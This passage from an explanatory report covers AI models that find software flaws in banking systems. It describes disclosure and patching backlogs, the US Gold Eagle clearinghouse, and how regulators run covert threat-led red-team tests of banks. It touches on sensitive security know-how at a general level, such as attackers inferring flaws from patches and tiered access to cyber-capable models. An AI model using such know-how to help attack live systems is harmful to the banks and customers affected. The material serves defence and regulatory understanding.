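It is also unclear what the briefing would cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* described the subject as vulnerabilities that Mythos had been identifying in the global financial system. Reuters described it similarly, but its next sentence said Anthropic would discuss the model's capabilities. A list of unpatched flaws would be risky to send to authorities in the FSB's 24 countries and jurisdictions, while an account of capabilities could safely go to every member. Anthropic therefore more likely planned an overview with a few examples, perhaps of flaws already fixed. The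 report of the plan came 41 days after the April announcement.

### From large banks to smaller ones

Banks in the access schemes could pass on what they learned. Reuters reported separately that large banks were sharing findings with smaller ones, for which the model's cost and computing requirements were barriers. Anthropic says that Glasswing members shared information and best practices with each other, but those members all had the model already.

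How much a smaller bank gained depended on what it was told. If a large bank finds a flaw in software it wrote itself, nobody else can use the finding directly, although a description of the type of mistake might help others look for it. A flaw in a widely used product is much more useful to share, but the details normally stay private until the maker has a patch. For a smaller bank without the model, the most practical early help may be advice on method, such as which systems to scan first and how many false alarms to expect.

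Model prices fell during the year. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A scan that reads 500 million tokens of code and writes 50 million tokens of analysis would have cost more than $15,000 with Mythos Preview. It costs $7,500 with Mythos 5 and $6,000 with Mythos 5.2. Even a small bank could probably afford an occasional scan at the later prices, but repeated scans of a large codebase would become expensive.

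The price of using the model doesn't cover the work of verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws it finds. Anthropic says this work is now the bottleneck in cybersecurity. It will strain a small bank with three security staff more than it strains JPMorgan Chase. A small bank also tends to buy most of its software and may not have the source code to scan, so it depends on its suppliers to search for flaws.

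In August Anthropic introduced a way round some of these barriers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can prompt the model directly and steer it towards harm, and much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, and began working with other security companies to build the model into their products. A bank that already buys security monitoring from one of those companies could eventually benefit from Mythos without staff who know how to use it.

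### Who can use the models in December 2026

By late November Anthropic offered several ways to access a model of this class, and how much a bank's own staff can do depends on which one the bank chooses.

| Route | Who can use it | What a bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | The same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky security work |
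| Claude Security, running on Mythos 5.2 | Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Suspected flaws in code the bank owns, with ratings for severity and confidence and a suggested fix |
| Other companies' security products, announced in August | Customers of those companies | Only the product's output, such as an alert or a patch |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Security teams that Anthropic has vetted | Direct use of the model |

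Security teams apply for direct use through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also covers versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with advanced cyber capabilities. A bank therefore no longer needs to be a Glasswing partner to ask for the strongest model, though Anthropic still decides whom to accept. In August, Anthropic said it was continuing to expand Glasswing with the US government for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

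The data terms may matter to a bank as much as the price. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. That data could include the bank's source code and details of unpatched flaws, so the bank would be trusting a second organisation with information that would help an attacker. Eligible customers of the verification programme that already had a zero-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also plans a system that would monitor data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

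OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic published a comparison in which Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, but each developer used its own tasks, so a bank can't use the two figures to choose between the models. In September Crisanto and colleagues described OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme as open to verified security users, with safeguards against harmful use still in place. The main difference from Glasswing in the spring was that a security team could seek access by proving its identity, without first being chosen as a partner. Anthropic's verification programme has since brought the two companies' approaches closer together.

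JPMorgan Chase first got access to Mythos Preview seven months before Mythos 5.2 became available to vetted applicants. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, as AISI estimated in July, many smaller banks could first apply for direct access at about the time when attackers could download a model comparable to April's Mythos Preview. These banks would be applying for a stronger model than JPMorgan Chase first received, but they would have had little of the head start that Glasswing gave its first partners.

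## How does a flaw found by a model become a fix in a bank?

Most banks first encounter a flaw found by a model when they receive a software update that fixes it. Before that, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the software's maintainers and wait for them to write a patch. The bank then has to test the patch, install it and check that it worked. In the earlier example of the payment library with the overlong account names, a model might find the mistake in an afternoon, but the later steps usually take weeks or months.

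### From a suspected flaw to a report

When a Claude model flags a possible flaw in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm tries to reproduce it. For the payment library, a tester would build a file with an overlong account name and see whether the receiving program ran the sender's commands. The tester then reassesses how serious the flaw is, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, gives the results for 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62%) high or critical.

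Many reports reach maintainers before anyone else has confirmed the flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send suspected flaws straight away, and by 22 May it had sent 1,129 of these. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the total for the same day as 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, so maintainers had to do the checking for about seven in ten reports.

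Maintainers often disagree with the model about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A bank that sorted its work by the model's rating would treat many ordinary flaws as emergencies. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, which will probably happen more often the longer findings wait for review.

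### The 90-day window

Security specialists use the term *coordinated disclosure* for telling the software's maker about a flaw before making it public. Under the convention that Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes sooner. The private period keeps the details from attackers while the maker works, and the deadline puts pressure on the maker, which might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed for years. The 45 days after a patch give users time to install it.

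A government agency sometimes acts as go-between, which in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, CISA analyses a reported flaw with the supplier and may help to produce, test and distribute a fix or workaround before the flaw is made public. In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for organisations that want to receive reports of flaws.

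Suppose Anthropic finds the flaw in the payment library on day 0 and reports it on day 10. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so they release the patch on day 24, and the details become public on day 69. A bank that needs 43 days, the median Verizon found for 2025, finishes patching on day 67, two days before the details become public. But if the library came inside a supplier's product, and the supplier took 30 days to release its own update, the bank would finish on day 97, four weeks after the details became public. This timeline is optimistic, because the two-week average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet.

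Attackers don't have to wait until day 69 either, because the patch itself reveals the flaw. If the patch adds a single line that rejects account names longer than 70 characters, attackers can tell from that line what to send to a machine still running the old version. From day 24 the bank is in more danger than it was the day before, even though the software's maker has done everything right.

Users can have little time to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, came out on 21 October. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Six days after the release, Ahmed (2026) reported in *CISA Confirms PHP2Shell Exploitation, Orders Federal Agencies to Patch* that attackers were already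 using the flaws.

The Hacker News reports in *Hackers Exploit Two GeoServer Flaws as Researchers Warn of Unauthenticated RCE Chains* (2026) that in November attackers exploited two newly patched flaws in GeoServer, free software for publishing map data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Two Newly Disclosed GeoServer Vulnerabilities Under Attack* that researchers had combined the two with other bugs to run their own code on a server without logging in. Neither case proves that the attackers worked from the patches rather than from published descriptions, but a bank still running the old version faces much the same risk either way.

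### Where the work piles up

In April Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The May figures were similar, with 97 known patches for 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, or 0.4%. That percentage makes maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had told them about only 1,596 of the flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

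Comparing reports with patches is fairer. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects and 629 patched.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

In the 164 days (23.4 weeks) between the two counts, maintainers received 3,491 reports, about 149 a week, and fixed 532 flaws, about 23 a week. The backlog therefore grew by about 126 flaws a week, and ten more weeks at these rates would add about 1,260. If Anthropic had sent no more reports after 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the remaining backlog.

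The counts are rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings before the November update, so the true rate of new reports was probably a little higher than 149 a week. Anthropic also misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. But even if maintainers had patched twice as many flaws as Anthropic knew of, the backlog would still have grown by more than 100 a week.

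Part of the backlog is new, since maintainers have had little time to deal with October's reports, but that can't explain all of it. They had 1,596 reports on 22 May, and more than five months later Anthropic knew of only 629 patches across old and new reports. Unless about 970 of the May reports were duplicates, mistakes or fixed without Anthropic's knowledge, some flaws were still unpatched after the 90-day deadline. A finder who kept strictly to that deadline would then have to publish flaws that users cannot fix.

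Patching is the slowest of the stages Anthropic counts. Its total of suspected flaws rose from 23,019 in May to the 26,153 that Garrity cites from the late-summer update. That is roughly 230 a week, against 149 reported and 23 patched. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A model that was better at finding flaws would only lengthen their queue, unless it also wrote patches they could trust.

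Maintainers seem to patch serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%) but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). So the 4,458 open reports probably contain a smaller share of serious flaws than the full set of 5,087 did.

Organisations that own the code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But its May update does not include a patch count for the more than 10,000 serious flaws that its partners found in their own products.

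### Why the bank often cannot fix it

A bank can fix software it wrote itself, such as its mobile app, as soon as its developers have time, but it depends on others to fix most of what it runs. It seldom has the source code for a supplier's product or the right to alter it, and making its own changes might end the supplier's support. A cloud provider patches its own machines when it chooses, and the bank may never learn that a flaw existed. Some old systems run on versions that the maker no longer supports, so no patch will come. The bank then has to upgrade, which can break other programs, or isolate the machine from the rest of the network.

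A bank also has to know which of its software contains the flaw. Many commercial products contain open-source code, but few makers document it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. In 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does, and CISA and private companies spent months finding and repairing the affected software. A bank searching for the payment library could easily miss the copy inside a supplier's invoicing product.

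Banks also have to deal with a large volume of fixes. Microsoft's November 2026 release fixed 1,095 flaws, 64 of them critical, according to *November's Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so a bank doesn't have to install them one by one. But if an update breaks one of the bank's programs, postponing it means postponing every other fix inside. Severity scores are also an imperfect guide to which fixes can wait. The one flaw in the November release that attackers were known to be using, in the Outlook mail program, scored only 6.5 out of 10.

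For systems that have to run almost all the time, the number of fixes a bank can install is limited by the time it can schedule for changes. Suppose a bank may change its core payment system only between two and six on Sunday mornings. Each change needs an hour to install, half an hour to check and half an hour in reserve to undo it, so the bank can make two changes a week. More engineers wouldn't raise that number. The bank would need a second copy of the system to take over during the work, which is expensive and takes far longer than 90 days to build.

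These constraints may help explain why Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US list of those under attack, even though these are the ones to fix first. A faster supply of patches might therefore not make banks much safer on its own. For open-source flaws, the maintainers are the bottleneck until a patch is out, and then the bottleneck is the organisations that have to install it.

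In the meantime, a bank can block the files that trigger the flaw. It can also take measures such as stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs, which Anthropic recommends because they work whether or not a particular patch arrives in time.

After installing the patch, the bank still has to check that every affected machine is running the new version, including any that were switched off during the update. It also has to confirm that the original malicious file fails on a test copy of the system, and search the logs for signs of an earlier break-in, because patching the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it.

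### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to organise this sequence through a clearing house called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up. The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July and said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of War. The job went to a finance ministry partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos and because Treasury Secretary Bessent has presented the project as a way to protect financial institutions.

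Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that AI models have found. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), its platform removes duplicates, sets priorities and passes selected findings to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. A team there that has coordinated disclosures since 1988 then contacts the software's maker. A bank that has suffered a break-in reports it through the usual incident channels rather than to Gold Eagle, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

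Gold Eagle is voluntary, so no developer, bank or software maker has to report a flaw. It coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It can tell a supplier that a flaw is urgent, but the supplier can still take three months to fix it.

How much the clearinghouse helps depends on which stage it speeds up. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the worry about validating findings was "probably a bit outdated", because users of Mythos had become much better at sorting real flaws from false ones. Removing duplicates looks more useful, given how many Anthropic found among its own reports. But neither validating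 findings nor removing duplicates produces patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a senior official as saying that government and industry engineers would help to fix flaws, but accounts of the launch don't give the number of engineers. If there were enough of them, their work would be the most valuable part of the clearinghouse.

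At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect the data. They were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks, although reports were already coming in. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other gaps, including how the programme would choose software to test, how long participants would keep a finding to themselves, and whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime. The last gap matters most to a bank, because it may be a customer without being a participant. K&L Gates said the programme could conflict with companies' own disclosure schedules, and the government had published no procedure for settling such conflicts.

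A store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". She also said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for a government scheme. Industry had already started its own, including Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Cybersecurity Dive also reported the launch of Athena by Chainguard and partners including JPMorgan Chase.

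Little has been published about Gold Eagle since July. On 14 August CISA released a fact sheet describing it as software for taking in, validating and deduplicating AI-found reports, and told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE. Later that month CISA said Gold Eagle would supplement private schemes, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. None of the accounts up to early September includes the number of flaws received, confirmed or patched, so outsiders cannot do the calculation for Gold Eagle that Anthropic's dashboard allows. Moussouris had urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start for this reason.

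It is also doubtful whether banks will contribute. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports an unpatched flaw in its own systems creates a written record that it knew about the flaw. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share threat information with the federal government under the act's conditions. K&L Gates cautions that reports sent through a university-run platform might not qualify.

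That law was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". In September the House of Representatives approved an extension, but only until 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). A bank deciding in early December whether to share details of a flaw that might take six months to patch could not count on the law's protection lasting until the patch came out.

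## How does a threat-led test of a bank work?

Since 2014, financial authorities have used threat-led tests to find out whether a bank's staff would notice an intruder. They send hired attackers into the bank's live systems without its defenders' knowledge. Patching reported flaws doesn't show whether staff would notice an intruder who came in another way. AISI's simulated networks don't show this either, because nobody was defending them. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which supplements DORA, sets out the steps and most of the deadlines.

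### The difference from an ordinary penetration test

Article 24 of DORA requires all but the smallest financial institutions in the EU to run ordinary security tests at least once a year on the systems that support their critical or important functions. These tests can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. In a penetration test, a specialist typically tries to break into one system, such as the bank's mobile app, and reports the weaknesses found. The bank's security staff often know the test is happening.

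In a threat-led test, the testers pursue a goal across the whole organisation. They might imitate the criminal group described earlier, which deceives bank help desks by phone. After talking their way into an account, they would move from the office network towards the payment system and try to reach the screen where staff approve transfers. Unlike a test of the mobile app, this would show the bank whether the help desk checked the caller's identity, whether anyone noticed the strange login, and how long it took to block the account.

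A threat-led test is a poor way to compile a list of flaws, because the attackers need only one route and may leave dozens of others untested. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the model for the Commission's rules, describes these tests as snapshots and doesn't give a pass or fail. Doing well in one is not a good reason for a bank to stop its yearly scans.

### The people involved

The bank's *control team* runs the test. It is a small group of senior staff who are told about any serious security alarm. Its leader makes the day-to-day decisions, and the team keeps the bank's board informed.

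The *blue team* is everyone who defends the bank's systems, including help-desk staff and, where relevant, employees of the bank's suppliers. They don't know a test is under way. The *red team* carries out the attack. A separate *threat-intelligence provider*, always from outside the bank, researches who might attack this particular bank and how, and proposes attacks for the red team to imitate.

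The authority assigns a *test manager* and at least one alternate, who follow every phase and check that the bank keeps to the rules. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to choose people who are not supervising the same bank during the test. It wants the bank to treat the test as a chance to learn, which is harder when the test manager also writes the bank's supervisory assessment.

In the UK scheme, CBEST, by contrast, supervisors belong to the regulator's team alongside cyber specialists, according to the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulators use the results to form a view of the bank's security. The control team is called the control group, and the bank needs the regulator's approval to add or remove a member.

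### One EU test, from the letter to the final plan

Suppose the authority notifies a large bank on 4 January 2027 that it must carry out a test. The bank has three months, until 4 April, to send the authority its opening documents. These include a project plan, the name of the control team's leader, the secure channels everyone will use, and a code name for the test. Once the authority accepts the documents, the bank sets up its control team.

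By 4 July, six months after the notification, the bank must also submit a board-approved scope document. The document lists all the bank's critical or important functions and explains why each is in or out of the test. It sets preliminary *flags*, the objectives that the attackers will try to reach. For a payment system, a flag might be to prepare a fraudulent transfer of €1 million without releasing it. The bank has to hire its testers and threat-intelligence provider before the testing phase, and it can't sign a contract with any that the authority considers unqualified.

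The threat-intelligence work then takes about four weeks, which was typical in earlier tests but is not a legal limit. The provider examines the bank from the outside, searching for leaked passwords, web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's own, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. It then proposes several attacks, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. One may imitate a threat that the provider expects but nobody has yet seen. The phase ends with a report on the bank's likely attackers, which the authority must approve. In the example, this happens around 1 August.

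The red team uses this report to write a test plan, and the ECB suggests allowing two to three weeks for this. The plan describes how the testers expect to get into the bank's systems, move through them and get out, and which techniques they may and may not use. The control team and the authority must both approve it.

The attack can then begin, on 15 August in the example. Article 11 of the Commission's regulation requires it to last at least 12 weeks, however small the test. A large bank with many suppliers may need longer. The testers can carry out their attacks one after another or all at once, and they report to the control team and the test managers at least weekly.

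Testers often have less time than real attackers, who might prepare for months and don't have to obey the law. When testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as information or access that a more patient attacker could have obtained. For example, if the testers can't get past the bank's email filter in four weeks, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's login. They could then spend the remaining eight weeks seeing what an intruder could do with it. The ECB advises against handing over the flags themselves or switching off security controls.

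The final report must list every leg-up the testers received, because a test in which the bank handed over a login does not show that an attacker could have stolen one. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" gives the model a similar head start. A bank reading either result should assess separately how likely an intruder is to get that far.

The defenders may also catch the testers. For example, an analyst might notice the strange login in week five and raise the alarm. The control team is senior enough to hear of it and can stop colleagues from calling the police. It then proposes a way to continue the test in secret, which the test managers must approve. If the test can't continue in secret, the testers and defenders can, as a last resort, continue together in a limited joint exercise. Time spent on the joint exercise still counts towards the 12 weeks.

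In the example, the attack could end on 7 November at the earliest. The leader of the control team then tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks, until 5 December, to report which flags they reached, which routes failed and which vulnerabilities they found. The blue team has ten weeks from the end of the attack, until 16 January 2028, to report which steps it detected, with its logs as evidence. The testers and the blue team also go through the attack together within those ten weeks.

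Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan. If the authority gave every approval on the day it received the documents, this final deadline would fall on 12 March 2028. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test.

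The example takes just over 14 months because the bank uses every deadline in full. A bank that already had its testers lined up could finish sooner. The Bank of England puts the average CBEST test at nine to 12 months, including about 14 weeks for the attack phase.

Even a quick test is slow compared with the development of AI models. In the example, the report on likely attackers is seven months old by the time the remediation plan is due. If Bailey's estimate of a frontier model's shelf life is right, two or three new models could appear in that time. The rules allow some updating. The threat-intelligence provider has to remain available during the attack, and the control team and test managers can agree to change the plan.

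### Keeping a live test safe

Testers attack the systems the bank uses to serve its customers, because a copy would not show how staff respond. The European Commission acknowledges that the test could cause crashes, interrupt critical services, or damage or expose data. A mistake in a payment system could also affect other banks.

The control team has to assess the risks, including possible effects on financial stability, before the test and keep reviewing them throughout. It must consult the test managers, and it must revise its safeguards if the authority finds them inadequate. The ECB also tells banks to make sure, before testing starts, that they can restore the systems from backups.

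The regulation forbids testers from intentionally interrupting a critical function, destroying equipment without permission or touching systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB's framework also requires the contracts to forbid blackmail, threats and bribes. In the UK, testers without the proper permission could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act, so the Bank of England doesn't let a test proceed until the bank confirms that the contracts are in place.

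These limits make the test less realistic. A criminal gang might bribe a system administrator, and a bank that withstood the red team would not know whether it could withstand such an attack. Testers can partly make up for this with a "leg-up", which means starting with access to an administrator's account, as if they had already bribed the administrator.

Someone also has to be able to stop the test quickly. Under the EU rules, the leader of the control team may suspend it in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to data or to an important service. The ECB's framework lets the control team order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage. CBEST's control group can also order a temporary halt. One reason to suspend a test is that the bank has discovered a real intruder in its systems. The ECB wants the red team to log all its actions for its report and the later review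 with the defenders, and this log could also help tell the testers' traces from the intruder's.

Afterwards, the testers must remove their malicious software and any hidden ways back in, cut the connections through which they controlled the bank's machines, tell the bank which accounts they compromised, and securely delete the passwords they collected. The regulation also calls for kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test. For example, a tester's program could shut itself down if it reached a machine outside the agreed list or was still running on 8 November.

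### Who may act as the attacker

A bank's own staff could probably attack its systems quickly because they know them well, but they also know what its alarms can detect. The ECB's framework says this knowledge makes a test less realistic, and it recommends that any internal team include at least one experienced outsider.

DORA requires the larger banks that the ECB supervises directly to use external testers. Other institutions can use their own staff if the authority approves and confirms that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the bank or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. These institutions must still use external testers for at least every third test. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

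An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their employer must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. If a bank can't find a qualified provider, it may in exceptional circumstances hire one that doesn't meet all these requirements, as long as it records how it will manage the extra risk. If the testers and the threat-intelligence staff come from the same company, the company must keep the two groups separate.

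In the UK, the Bank of England instead accredits the companies that may carry out CBEST tests, which must also belong to CREST, a membership body for security firms. Each company must employ people who have passed CREST's examinations in managing or carrying out simulated attacks. Although the bank pays the testers, they must tell the regulator if they suspect that it is manipulating the test to get a flattering report, for example by warning its defenders or leaving a weak system out of the scope.

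### Where the schemes come from and whom they bind

The Bank of England developed CBEST with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, and it was the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*. British regulators have used it since 2014. They usually ask a bank to take a test as part of regular supervision, but they can also ask for one after an incident, and a bank can volunteer. The guide describes this as a request, though a bank would find it hard to refuse one from its own supervisor. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws lessons from recent tests, still describes the scheme as a highly effective regulatory tool.

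The ECB and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that authorities in each country can choose to adopt and adapt. Germany's version is called TIBER-DE and the Netherlands' TIBER-NL. Authorities that adopt the framework can decide whether to invite or require institutions to take part. It can also apply outside finance, for instance to telecoms companies.

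DORA turned this largely voluntary practice into a legal duty for the most important institutions. Articles 26 and 27 contain the main requirements, and the Commission's detailed rules entered into force in July 2025. The ECB revised TIBER-EU in January 2025 to match DORA, so a bank can meet its legal duty with a TIBER-EU test if it also fulfils the authority's formal requirements.

The Commission's rules list institutions that must test unless the authority decides that their size, importance or risks don't justify it. The list includes systemically important banks, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets) and central securities depositories. It also includes the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can add others, such as a crypto-asset firm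 that has become important to the financial system.

DORA requires a test at least every three years, but the authority may ask an institution to test more or less often, depending on its risks and circumstances.

| Scheme | Who must test | Who orders it | How often | Who may attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA tests, EU | Systemically important banks and other major institutions, unless exempted | The responsible national authority, or the ECB for the largest banks | At least every three years, but the authority can change this | External testers for the largest banks; elsewhere also approved internal staff, with external testers at least every third test |
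| TIBER-EU, where DORA does not apply | Whoever the adopting authority decides; many tests are voluntary | The authority that adopted the framework | Normally every three years | External testers, or internal staff in exceptional cases |
| CBEST, UK | Firms and market infrastructures that regulators ask | The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority agree the list | As part of regular supervision or after an incident | Accredited outside companies |

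An international bank could face several of these schemes at once. EU authorities recognise each other's tests through the attestation. A British bank can ask to run a CBEST test jointly with foreign regulators, but those regulators must agree and the test must still meet CBEST's minimum criteria. The G7's 2018 principles for such tests guide firms and authorities but are not binding.

Several other financial centres have their own versions. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority introduced iCAST in 2016 as part of a wider cybersecurity programme for banks. Singapore's banking association published guidelines for "adversarial attack simulation exercises" (AASE) in 2018 with the central bank's support. Australia's financial regulators launched CORIE in 2020, beginning with a pilot, and Canada's banking supervisor published its I-CRT framework for large banks and insurers in 2023. The legal force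 of these schemes varies, and Singapore's is industry guidance rather than law.

The United States has no national scheme like CBEST or the DORA tests. New York's financial regulator requires the firms it licenses to carry out a penetration test every year, but the test need not be a covert attack based on threat intelligence. A large American bank may still undergo a threat-led test abroad, for example if an EU authority classes its European subsidiary as systemically important.

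## How do the frameworks choose what to test and which attacker to imitate?

Before testing starts, the bank and the authority have to agree which services the testers will attack and what kind of attacker they will imitate. The list of services changes slowly, because a bank that handles payments this year will probably handle them next year. The choice of attacker depends on assumptions about the attacker's skill, time and money, which a new AI model can overturn within months.

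### From a function to a flag

In the EU, scoping starts with the bank's critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would materially harm its finances, interrupt its services or stop it from meeting its legal obligations. The European Commission gives banks seven criteria for choosing among these functions, such as how hard a function would be to replace, how many other institutions depend on it and what its failure would do to financial stability. Banks should also consider a function's symbolic or political status. A small unit that pays out state pensions might be tested even if it earns the bank almost nothing.

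If a bank puts instant payments in scope, it traces the systems, people and suppliers that the service depends on. The systems might include the payment engine, the screen where staff approve large transfers and the connection to the settlement service. The people include those who approve transfers and the administrators who maintain the engine. A cloud company may host the engine, and another supplier may maintain its software.

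The bank sets at least one flag for each system, and the ECB wants each flag tied to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Testers might copy a customer's payment records (confidentiality), change the account number on a pending transfer (integrity), or gain enough access to shut down the engine (availability).

The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions per bank. Testers may not attack all of them, depending on the threat intelligence. They can enter through any part of the bank's network, so a forgotten training server could be their way to the payment engine. The bank may also add systems that aren't critical in themselves. Adding backups, for example, makes sense for a test that imitates extortionists, who often try to destroy them first.

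### Who proposes the scope and who approves it

In the UK, the regulator first identifies what the Bank of England calls important business services. These are services to someone outside the bank, and disrupting them could, for example, threaten financial stability or cause clients intolerable harm. The bank then proposes the systems behind those services and gives its reasons. In the EU, the bank writes the first list itself.

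| Decision | DORA tests, following TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions or services | The bank chooses and explains any it leaves out | The regulator identifies them |
| Which systems | The bank | The bank proposes them after assessing the impact of their failure |
| What testers try to achieve | The bank sets flags and discusses them with the test manager | The bank and the regulator agree |
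| Final approval | The bank's board, then the authority | The regulator reviews the document and a senior bank executive signs it |
| Several institutions in one test | Detailed rules for pooled and joint tests | Tests with foreign regulators, but the main guide doesn't describe a pooled test |

The Asia-Pacific schemes leave more of the initial decision to the bank. Singapore's scheme is industry guidance, so a bank that follows it sets its own scope. In Hong Kong, banks first rate their own exposure to cyber risk, and those with a medium or high rating must take an iCAST test.

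A regulator that chooses the services can test the same one at several banks and compare the results. A bank that chooses them may know better which service would do the most harm if it failed, but it also has a reason to leave out an embarrassing one. The EU's requirement to explain omissions reduces that risk. In both schemes, though, the bank then lists the systems and could still leave some out. A supervisor can easily see that payments are missing from a scope document, but would struggle to notice a missing server that only the bank's engineers know about.

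### Suppliers and pooled tests

If a supplier runs part of a critical function, a test that stops at the bank's own network misses that part. The ECB therefore expects the scope to include outsourced systems in most cases, and recommends that banks include the right to test them in supplier contracts. The bank has to state in the scope document which suppliers support each system. A supplier's staff can also sit on the control team.

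Under CBEST, the control group is responsible for arranging a supplier's participation where the test needs it. The Bank of England also expects an attack through a supplier and one by a malicious insider to be considered in every CBEST test, even if the bank tests neither.

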